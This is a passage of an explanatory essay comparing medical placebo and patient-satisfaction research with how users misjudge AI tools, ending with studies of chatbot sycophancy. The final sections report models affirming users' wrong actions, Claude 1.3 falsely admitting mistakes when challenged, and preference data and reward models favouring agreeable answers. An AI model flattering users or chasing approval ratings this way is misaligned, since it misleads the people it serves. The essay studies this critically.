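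Wechsler and colleagues describe a larger trial in which 610 asthma patients received either a placebo or the drug montelukast, and staff presented the treatment more optimistically to some patients than to others. Presenting the placebo optimistically improved what patients reported but did not change their lung function. With montelukast, optimism affected neither. In older experiments, strong suggestion seemed to alter FEV1, a measure of lung function, markedly. However, most of those experiments had no untreated group, and the two that had one found no placebo effect.

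### The dispute over placebo relief

The asthma study started an argument about whether its patients had benefited from the placebos. Daniel Moerman, an anthropologist who wrote the accompanying editorial, thought they had. According to MDedge, he pointed out that patients had sought care because they were wheezing and felt suffocated, not because of a low FEV1. He wanted the outcomes that patients prefer to "trump the judgment of the physician" for conditions that consist largely of symptoms, among which he counted migraine, back pain, depression and asthma.

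David Gorski, a cancer surgeon, replied on the website Science-Based Medicine that this would be dangerous in asthma. Untreated inflammation can narrow the airways further over time, and a patient with weak lungs who feels well is more likely than she realises to have a crisis if she catches an infection. He put deaths from asthma at about 250,000 a year worldwide. He also mentioned that after a blow to the head, a patient can be clear-headed and feel fine for hours while blood collects inside her skull, and that she may die without a scan.

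The US agency that funded the study took a middle position. Its summary, *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, counts relief from chest tightness and breathlessness as a beneficial effect. It adds that the placebos did not improve the restricted airflow that makes untreated asthma life-threatening.

Whether feeling better benefits a patient depends largely on what she does next. The extra relief is a gain if she keeps taking her medicine, and it would be odd to tell her she is wrong about feeling less breathless. But she may stop treatment she needs because she feels well. Moerman required that a treatment have no negative effects in the short or long term, but nobody can check that in two hours. Gorski had no evidence that anyone in the study came to harm, and relied on what doctors know about the course of the disease.

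Asthma therefore seems a poor example for Moerman's argument, which works better for back pain, where the pain is usually most of the problem. The researchers concluded that doctors should rely more on objective measures in treating asthma, but added that emergency visits and quality of life may matter more to patients than FEV1. Emergency visits would be a good test for both sides, since they reveal dangerous false reassurance and patients want to avoid them.

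The same question applies to a chatbot that makes a symptom less frightening. A satisfaction rating taken at the end of the conversation can't show whether the user then sees a doctor or stays at home.

### Two procedures tested against a sham

Patients' reports are a less reliable guide to whether a treatment works after surgery than after using an inhaler, because an operation creates strong expectations and patients usually know they have had one. For years, many people with knee arthritis reported relief after arthroscopy, in which a surgeon inserts a small camera into the joint and may wash it out (lavage) or also trim damaged tissue (débridement). No one had a good explanation for why either procedure should relieve arthritis.

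Moseley and colleagues (2002), in *A controlled trial of arthroscopic surgery for osteoarthritis of the knee*, randomly assigned 180 patients to lavage, débridement or a placebo operation, in which surgeons cut the skin and simulated a débridement without putting the instrument into the joint. Neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them knew which operation each patient had had. Over two years, the researchers collected three self-reported scores for pain and two for function, and timed patients as they walked and climbed stairs. Neither surgery group reported less pain or better function than the placebo group at any point.

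The evidence in this trial that the operation was ineffective came mostly from the patients' own reports. Earlier self-reports had seemed to favour the operation because patients knew they had undergone it and many studies had no control group. In the asthma study, by contrast, patients' reports did not reflect a real improvement in airflow, even though the study included a placebo for comparison.

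*A randomized trial of arthroscopic surgery for osteoarthritis of the knee* (2008) later compared surgery plus physical and medical therapy with the same therapy alone. It used no sham surgery, so patients knew whether they had been operated on. The surgery patients had improved more after three months, but the difference then disappeared and did not return over the rest of the two years. The operation may have had a brief physical effect, but expectation is the more likely cause of the early advantage, because Moseley and colleagues had found no advantage over sham surgery at any point.

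Angina is chest pain that occurs when narrowed arteries supply too little blood to the heart. In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a doctor threads a thin tube into the narrowed artery, widens the artery with a balloon and usually leaves a small mesh tube, or stent, to hold it open. Patients commonly said that PCI relieved their pain, but the evidence came from trials in which they knew they had undergone the procedure.

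In 2017, the ORBITA trial compared stenting (PCI) with a placebo procedure in patients who were already taking a full course of angina medicines. Cardiovascular News' *PCI improves angina symptoms without medication in ORBITA-2 trial* reports that stenting did not improve exercise tolerance or chest pain more than the placebo did. Some doctors took this to mean that the relief their patients described had been a placebo effect.

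The same research group then ran ORBITA-2, for which patients stopped their angina medicines. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ORBITA-2* (2023), the researchers recorded symptoms for two weeks, randomised 301 patients to PCI or a placebo procedure, and followed them for 12 weeks. The main outcome was a daily symptom score from 0 to 79, based largely on the chest pain that patients reported. The average score at the end was 2.9 after PCI and 5.6 after the placebo procedure. Patients who had PCI also lasted about a minute longer on a treadmill, roughly 700 seconds against 641.

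The patients' belief that stents relieve angina was therefore partly right. The two trials' results are compatible because medicines in the first trial may already have removed most of the pain that a stent could have relieved. Whether a stent benefits a patient depends on what medicines she is taking, just as the value of a chatbot's advice depends on what other help its user has.

ORBITA-2 was too small and too short, at 301 patients and 12 weeks, to show whether stenting prevents heart attacks or deaths (American College of Cardiology, *Objective Randomized Blinded Investigation With Optimal Medical Therapy of Angioplasty*, 2023). It also included few women, and most of its patients had fairly mild angina (American College of Cardiology, 2024). But patients with stable angina have the procedure mainly to relieve symptoms, and their own reports were good evidence about symptom relief once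 they could be compared with reports from patients who had a sham procedure.

### Placebos compared with no treatment

Individual trials can't show how much placebos do in general. To try to find out, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche pooled 114 trials in which researchers had randomly assigned some patients to a placebo and others to no treatment (*Is the Placebo Powerless?*, 2001).

Placebos had a significant effect on subjective outcomes such as pain but not on objective measures, as Wechsler and colleagues summarise the result. For outcomes measured on a scale, the average effect was 0.36 standard deviations when patients reported the outcome themselves. For objective outcomes it was 0.12, small enough to be due to chance. The effect on pain was about 6.5 points on a 100-point scale, which many patients would hardly notice.

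The two researchers' 2010 update of the review, *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, included data from 202 trials. The average effect on patient-reported scales was now 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that placebos do not have important clinical effects in general, though they can affect what patients report, especially about pain and nausea. They also warned that such effects are difficult to separate from biased reporting.

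Critics replied that averaging across dozens of unrelated conditions can hide strong effects in a few of them. An average that includes infections, which no one expects a placebo to cure, is weak evidence about pain. Vase, Riley and Price made a more specific objection in *A comparison of placebo effects in clinical analgesic trials versus studies of placebo analgesia* (2002). In ordinary trials, where staff tell patients they may receive a placebo, the average effect on pain was 0.15 standard deviations. In experiments designed to study placebo pain relief, where experimenters usually try to convince people that the treatment works, it was 0.95.

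That difference fits Haygarth's advice about telling patients of the wonderful cures. It suggests that the size of a placebo effect depends heavily on how the treatment is presented, so the small averages in the reviews may underestimate what a confident doctor can achieve. But many of the experiments lasted only minutes and induced pain in healthy volunteers. Wechsler and colleagues also cite laboratory studies in which placebos changed brain activity and chemical signalling. These findings make it less likely that patients report relief only out of politeness, but they do not show that the relief lasts or that the underlying disease improves.

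Placebo effects appear mainly in what people report, which is also what user ratings of AI systems measure. A chatbot that presents itself well might raise its ratings in the same way, though medical trials can't show how much this happens.

### Patient satisfaction as a target

Journal Watch's *Podcast 126* (2011), an interview with Moerman, introduced his editorial as a call for clinicians to think less about laboratory measures and more about patients' satisfaction with treatment. From October 2012, US hospitals had a financial reason to think more about satisfaction, because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began basing part of its payments to hospitals on a survey of their patients.

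*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated their care overall and answered questions about how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and spent time with them. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter had 8.8% higher total health spending and 9.1% higher spending on prescription drugs. They were less likely to visit an emergency department but more likely to be admitted to hospital, and their risk of death over the following years was 26% higher.

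The association may be due to confounding, in which a third factor influences both satisfaction and death. Seriously ill people see their doctors more often, may get more time and sympathy from them, and are more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health, chronic illness, age, income and earlier use of care. When they excluded people in poor health and those with three or more chronic diseases, the association with death became stronger, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a survey can't capture everything a doctor knows about how ill a patient is. A doctor who suspects that a patient is dying may be especially attentive to her before the decline shows up in any questionnaire.

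Satisfaction also seems unlikely to have caused so many deaths. Unnecessary tests, drugs and operations do kill some people, but it would take a great many of them to raise mortality by a quarter. The study is best read as evidence that satisfied patients are not reliably healthier, and as only weak evidence that satisfying patients harms them.

Doyle, Lennox and Bell reached a much more favourable conclusion in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (2013). They reviewed 55 studies across many diseases and settings and found that better patient experience usually went with safer and more effective care. Patients who reported better experiences were more likely to follow their treatment and use preventive services such as screening, and they tended to have better health outcomes. Most of these studies were also observational,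 and confounding can produce a positive link too, since a well-run hospital may have both friendlier nurses and fewer infections.

The review and the Fenton study conflict less than they seem to. Questions about experience often cover things the patient witnessed, such as whether anyone explained the side effects of a new medicine. She can report this reliably, and an explanation may well help her take the medicine correctly. An overall rating mixes such observations with her mood, her expectations and whether she got what she came for. But the two kinds of question overlap, and the Fenton study's satisfaction measure was based largely on questions about communication.

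The risk of making satisfaction a target is clearest when patients want a treatment that won't help them. Most coughs, colds and sore throats come from viruses, which antibiotics don't affect, and needless prescriptions cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. Martinez and colleagues examined 8,437 online consultations for such infections in *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction in Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (2018). Patients gave five stars to 90.9% of consultations that ended with an antibiotic prescription, 86.0% of those that ended with a different prescription, and 72.5% of those that ended with no prescription.

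These patients, like most chatbot users, rated a brief exchange on a screen before they could know how things would turn out. Doctors may have prescribed antibiotics to the patients who were more ill, so the figures don't prove that the prescriptions caused the higher ratings. But a doctor comparing her own ratings would still see higher ones when she prescribed antibiotics. Prescriptions for other drugs received nearly as many five-star ratings, which suggests that patients partly wanted a sign that the doctor had taken them seriously.

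The association between antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction is much weaker for whole practices. In *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care in England* (2016), Ashworth, White and colleagues compared about 7,800 general practices and estimated that a practice prescribing 25% fewer antibiotics would score 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower on patient satisfaction. Because practices' scores were so close together, this would lower its national ranking by 3 to 6 percentiles. A manager who watches the ranking could therefore overreact to a small difference in satisfaction.

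The most public dispute was about pain treatment. The US hospital survey used to ask patients how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. During the opioid epidemic, doctors complained that tying hospital payments to the answers pushed them to prescribe addictive painkillers. The Medicare agency said it knew of no studies linking the scores to opioid prescribing. But it stopped counting the pain questions towards payment, starting with the 2018 payment year, to remove even the appearance of an incentive.

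The agency also replaced the pain questions, starting with patients discharged in January 2018. The new questions asked whether staff had talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it. A nurse could get a good answer by discussing the risks of opioids and offering another treatment. But critics still feared that the questions gave staff an incentive to prescribe opioids, and the agency dropped them starting with patients discharged in October 2019. This removed any pressure the questions had created, but it also removed a way to find hospitals that left patients in avoidable pain.

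## How users misjudge the help AI gives them

Patients in the asthma trial could not feel how little a placebo inhaler had done for their breathing. AI users may find it just as hard to tell how much a tool has helped them. When the help is time saved, questions answered correctly or facts learned, researchers can measure it and compare it with what users believe. Flattery has little to do with these cases. A programmer who wants a bug fixed gains little from praise for his code, so if he still overrates the tool, the mistake needs another explanation.

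### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

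Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even the lower end is a slowdown. The outside experts METR asked were further off than the programmers, with economists predicting a time saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

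The programmers recorded how long they spent on each task, and METR checked some of the records against screen recordings. These times contradicted the programmers' own overall impression. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But to estimate how much AI had helped, they had to guess how long the same tasks would have taken without it, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

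The slowdown was found among programmers who knew their code extremely well and were using early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues wrote that programmers on new or unfamiliar projects might gain a lot, and that better models might speed up even the programmers in their study.

Newer tools probably do save programmers time. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, of 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, that began in August 2025. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the researchers consider the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks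 they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without.

METR therefore thinks the true saving is probably larger than the measured one. That is plausible, but it depends partly on programmers' own judgment of where AI helps them most, and the first trial gives some reason to distrust that judgment.

Models have also improved since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models for the same programming job. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helped compared with working without it.

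It is less clear whether people still overrate the help. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The survey can't show how large the error is, because METR did not measure anyone's work and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. The only study METR knew of that had collected both estimates and measurements from the same people was its own 2025 trial.

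The gap between the answers about speed and value points to a different mistake. Users who rate a tool by how quickly it finishes tasks may be right about the speed and still overrate the benefit. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart of her data in ten minutes when it would have taken her a day. But she wouldn't have made the chart without AI, and it may matter little to her project. METR (2026) found a similar problem when it analysed records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, a programming assistant. It estimated that tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without the assistant, but treated those figures as a loose upper limit on the real benefit.

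### Simple tasks

Most people who use chatbots aren't programmers, and many of their requests are small. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested tasks that anyone can do in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you message. In one of three studies, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take them alone and with help, some imagining help from AI and others from a highly intelligent person. The researchers randomly assigned a second, partly overlapping sample of 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants also rated their effort on a scale from 1 to 7.

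| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by AI | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People predicted their own speed well but expected the AI to be twice as fast as it was. The AI saved them 7.5 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the easier version of each task, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone, because participants had to write a prompt and read the answer. The AI saved time on longer jobs, such as writing a five-sentence product review. People made no comparable mistake about human help, which they expected to save only about 11 seconds.

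The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the AI group had to send at least one prompt for every task, even to add two numbers, which few people in a hurry would do. In a separate study where participants could choose whether to use AI, they still used it on 38% of the easier tasks, and Yu and colleagues found no evidence that it saved time overall. Second, people predicted the effect of help they only imagined, and the researchers didn't compare each person's prediction with that person's result. The predictions show what people expect of AI, which may differ from what they would say after using it.

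The third study comes closer to measuring what people believe after using AI. Some of its 592 participants had to do two tasks with AI, and others had to do two alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Because the assignment was random, using AI must have caused the shift. But the shift was small and occurred within a single session, and participants in general still agreed, correctly, that working alone was faster.

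*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar experiment by the same team, with 1,237 participants. The two papers share a design and a recruitment platform but differ in sample size and some tasks. For example, participants had to name five Olympic medallists in one and ten in the other. Neither paper mentions the other or makes clear whether any participants or data overlap, so the results shouldn't be treated as independent confirmations or the samples combined into a total of nearly 4,000 people.

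In one task in the smaller study, participants had to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example about rain and rainbows. People predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer than those who worked alone. GPT-4o gave long answers full of logical notation, and one participant asked it for a simpler explanation.

### Better answers and inflated confidence

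People can overrate a tool even when it helps them. Researchers at Aalto University gave about 500 people logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test and let half of them use ChatGPT. According to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news report on the study, people did better with ChatGPT but also overestimated how well they had done. The researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessments, so boasting is an unlikely explanation.

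Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone would answer 11 of 20 questions correctly alone, answers 14 correctly with ChatGPT, and believes she got 17. If she rates the chatbot highly, she is right that it helped but wrong about how much. A company that only wanted to know whether its product was better than nothing would reach the correct conclusion from her rating. But her overconfidence might hurt her if, for example, it led her to stop checking the answers.

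People also tend to overrate themselves without AI, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the error. But the people who do worst on a test usually overrate themselves the most (the Dunning-Kruger effect), and the Aalto researchers found that this pattern disappeared among ChatGPT users, who overestimated their performance however well they did. If users who did badly are about as pleased with their results as those who did well, their satisfaction ratings can't show which of them the chatbot helped.

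People who knew more about AI were more overconfident, which counts against the idea that expert users give more reliable ratings. But the researchers didn't assign people to know more or less about AI, so something else about those users may explain their confidence. In the smaller of the two studies of simple tasks, people's familiarity with AI did not predict how much time they expected it to save.

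### Learning with AI

In a recent experiment, students who used AI were roughly right about how it affected their learning, even though learning ought to be especially hard to judge. A student who has read a clear explanation may think she will remember it when she won't.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly chose which of 211 undergraduates could use AI while they spent up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay about it. All the students then took a short test without AI, and another about a week later. On the first test, the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%, even though only about two-thirds of the AI group had used AI. On the second test, the difference was still 5.1 points. Some students in the AI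 group broke the rules on the first test, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for at most a modest part of the gain.

Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed their scores, or would have changed them. Students without access to AI overestimated the effect. The average estimate from students allowed to use AI was close to the measured effect, and the kinds of students who gained most also believed they had gained most. Most individual estimates could still have been wrong, and the tests, with only five questions each, were too short to check them well. Still, this result is a clear exception to the pattern in the other studies, and it suggests that trying a tool can correct inflated expectations.

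A simple question about helpfulness was much less informative. Of the students who used AI, 88% called it helpful for the task. The researchers classified about half of the users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and about a third as having it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote better essays while they had access, but that advantage was gone a week later. If both sets of figures describe the same users, most of the students who had the AI do the work must have called it helpful, because only 12% of all users didn't. The AI did help them write the essay, but their answers to this question don't show whether it also helped them learn anything lasting.

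AI does not always improve learning. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant and then did substantially worse on a test taken without it.

### Help from an AI that did nothing

In all these studies, people knew whether they were using AI, so any effect on their performance could come partly from the tool and partly from their belief in it. Comparing them with a group that works without AI can't separate the two. The closest equivalent of a medical placebo trial is an experiment in which people believe an AI is helping them but none is running. If these people differ from a group that expects no help, belief is the likely cause, since no AI contributed.

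*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants. People solved word puzzles either with no system or with an interface that an AI supposedly adapted to them. The puzzles were equally difficult for everyone, and the interface gave no real help. Participants who believed in the AI expected to perform better, and they still believed this after finishing the puzzles.

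People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this doesn't prove that confidence improved their performance, because people who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect a good result. A later experiment, reported in *AI enhances our performance* (2023), gives stronger evidence that belief can affect performance. Participants who were told to expect poor results from a fake AI system still performed better and responded faster with it. The researchers conclude that warning people about an AI doesn't easily remove the effect of believing they have one.

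If so, an inert tool can produce a real benefit, unlike the placebo inhaler, which did not improve patients' breathing. A person who believes she has help may perform measurably better because she tries harder or decides more quickly. If she then rated the fake AI highly, she would be right that she did better but wrong about why. The effect isn't universal, as it did not appear in the study of the computer mouse that supposedly had AI support.

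These experiments work because the supposed AI operates in the background, where participants can't see that it is missing. A chatbot's help is text that the user reads, and researchers can't easily fake that without either helping the user or revealing the deception. Kosch and colleagues also had no group with a working AI, so they couldn't compare the effect of belief with the effect of real help. Their results do show that the description of a system can change how well people think they performed with it, which the researchers warn could bias studies that rely on users' judgements.

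### Why people get it wrong

Researchers have tested expectation more directly than the other possible causes, by giving some people a false belief and comparing them with others. Expectation may also explain the gap in METR's first trial. The programmers forecast a saving of 24% and, after weeks of contrary experience, reported a saving of 20%, so they may have repeated what they already believed. But METR didn't vary what the programmers expected, and Nate Rush, one of the researchers, acknowledged in an interview with Davison that the trial could not fully explain the gap (*Does AI really make coding faster?*).

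Another explanation, which Yu and colleagues offer as a conjecture, is that people mistake less effort for less time. Waiting for a chatbot to answer is easier than writing, so the minutes may seem to pass faster. Consistent with this, participants in both studies of simple tasks reported less effort with AI, although it did not reliably save time. But Yu and colleagues' results don't fit the explanation perfectly, because their participants overestimated the speed of AI even when they only imagined using it. The ease of those tasks probably didn't mislead them, though memories of earlier use might have. To test the explanation directly, researchers could vary how much effort a tool saves while keeping the time constant, then ask people how long they had spent.

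Ease is also a benefit in itself. Some of METR's programmers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Someone who finishes twenty minutes later but less tired may be better off. A high rating would be fair if they were rating how comfortable the work was, and it would mislead only a company that took it as evidence of speed.

Fluent writing may also contribute, because readers may take an answer's clarity as a sign that it is correct or that they have understood it. The Aalto researchers noticed that most people sent ChatGPT a single prompt per question and accepted the reply, which may have given them few clues about how well they were doing. The researchers suggest that asking users to explain their reasoning would help. Both explanations are plausible but untested here, since none of these experiments compared polished text with clumsy text or required some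 users to send more prompts than others.

Finally, users rarely see what would have happened without the AI, but this alone doesn't explain their errors. METR's programmers worked both with and without AI, on different tasks, and still got the direction of the effect wrong. The students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment studied under only one condition and got the size of the effect about right. This may be because the researchers asked the students to estimate an effect on their test scores, while the programmers had to compare dozens of hours of varied work with the time it would have taken without AI.

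## Agreement and flattery as causes of high ratings

The programmers in METR's trial overrated a tool that did little to flatter them. A chatbot that gives advice or opinions can also earn high ratings by telling users that they are right. If users enjoy hearing this whether or not it is true, ratings will rise without any benefit to them. Most experiments compare an agreeable chatbot with a more critical one. They generally find that agreement moderately raises ratings, but that people often prefer a correct answer to a flattering one.

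### Agreement, warmth and being right

A reply to the woman who asked whether to send her sister an angry message could be warm without agreeing, such as "You've clearly been hurt, but I think you'd regret sending this tonight," or it could agree coldly, such as "The message is accurate. Send it." A merely polite reply would not insult her, whether or not it agreed. Endorsing the message would be good advice rather than sycophancy if her sister has treated her badly and a frank message is the best way to say so.

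A thumbs-up doesn't record what the user liked about a response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users ask a chatbot whether their plan is sound, and 70 of the plans are. Users press thumbs-up 80% of the time when the chatbot endorses their plan and 50% of the time when it criticises it. A chatbot that endorses every plan gets 80 thumbs-ups and is wrong 30 times. One that judges every plan correctly gets 71 thumbs-ups, 56 from users with sound plans and 15 from the rest. Both chatbots give the 70 users with sound plans the same verdict, but only the accurate chatbot's endorsement gives them a reason to go ahead, because the other would have endorsed any plan.

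The flattering chatbot wins in this example because users can't tell when its praise is undeserved. If the 30 users with bad plans noticed often enough to press thumbs-up only 40% of the time, the chatbot would get 68 thumbs-up and lose. So the effect of flattery on ratings depends on how much people like agreement and how often they notice when it is undeserved.

### What preference data rewards

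Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a taste for agreement in data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful chatbots. They took 15,000 pairs of answers, each with a record of which one a person preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful and how empathetic they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

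P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)))

Each f is 1 if answer A shows more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal, and each w is that feature's weight. The formula is the logistic function that reward models use, with a weighted sum of named features instead of the difference in scores. If two answers differ in only one feature and its weight is 0.24, people should choose the answer with more of it 56% of the time.

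Each feature changed the probability that an answer would win by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

A weakness of this analysis is that GPT-4 labeled which answers were truthful and must have missed some errors. Users are often right, so an answer that matches their beliefs is often correct. Part of the apparent preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for truth that GPT-4's labels didn't capture.

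Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by starting from 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

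The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 showed a similar pattern. It usually scored the explained correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the sycophantic answer scored higher 95% of the time. That figure may overstate the effect of agreement, since the sycophantic answer gave reasons and the unexplained correction did not.

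The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, so the sycophantic answers weren't flattering them. When they chose a false answer, they had probably found it convincing. An answer that agrees with a mistaken user can therefore get high ratings even from a neutral judge, and hiring more non-expert judges wouldn't solve the problem. A user who holds the misconception has another reason to like the sycophantic answer, but the experiment did not measure the size of this effect.

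Chatbots of the time were agreeable. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Ratings probably caused only part of this sycophancy, since some was present before reinforcement learning began.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Sycophancy is harder to identify in a response about a personal conflict, such as a quarrel between sisters, than in one about a factual misconception, because there is no established correct answer to check it against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this harder case, which it calls social sycophancy: affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. This can occur even when a chatbot contradicts the user. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her,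 it rejects her statement but still affirms her actions.

The researchers tested 11 models on three sets of messages: requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts. In one case that The Decoder reports, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

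News reports widely repeated the finding that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This sounds like a ratio, but it appears to be an average of percentages that measure slightly different things:

| Messages | Human endorsement | AI endorsement | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | About 87% | 48 |
| Reddit posts that readers had condemned | 0% | 51% | 51 |
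| Descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts | Not given | 47% | 47 |

The 49 is more plausibly a difference in percentage points than a percentage increase. The average of 48, 51 and 47 rounds to 49. For the requests for advice, Cheng and colleagues describe the 48 as a difference from the human rate of 39%, so the models endorsed about 87% of actions. A 48% increase would have brought them to only 58%. For the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero because the researchers chose posts that readers had condemned, and a percentage increase from zero cannot be calculated.

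The 87% also covers only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, which for a typical model meant 885 of 3,027 requests for advice. The human advice came from popular Reddit comments and newspaper columnists, and it may be blunter than a friend's. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a reply to a letter about the study in *Science*, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. The tests ended in August 2025, so the models are now old.

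### What agreement did to people in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes posted on Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

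The table shows how much agreement changed each average, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
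| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants were randomly assigned, so the replies clearly caused these differences. Agreement left people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or make amends, and they rated it more highly. All the outcomes except the participants' letters are self-reports, and nobody checked whether anyone later apologised. In the letters, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. The letters are closer to real behaviour than the self-reports are, but most people would find it easier to apologise to an imaginary person than to a real one.

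It is harder to say whether agreement misled people about their real conflicts, because the researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes and no one judged who was in the right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The critical chatbot therefore took the other side whatever the user had done, and some participants who became less sure of themselves may have had good reason to be sure.

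The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference in ratings came from people rewarding agreement and how much from people marking down criticism. Cheng and colleagues say neutral replies were hard to use as a comparison because people often took them as approval. For example, if the chatbot had simply corrected the grammar of the angry message, the woman might have taken that as permission to send it.

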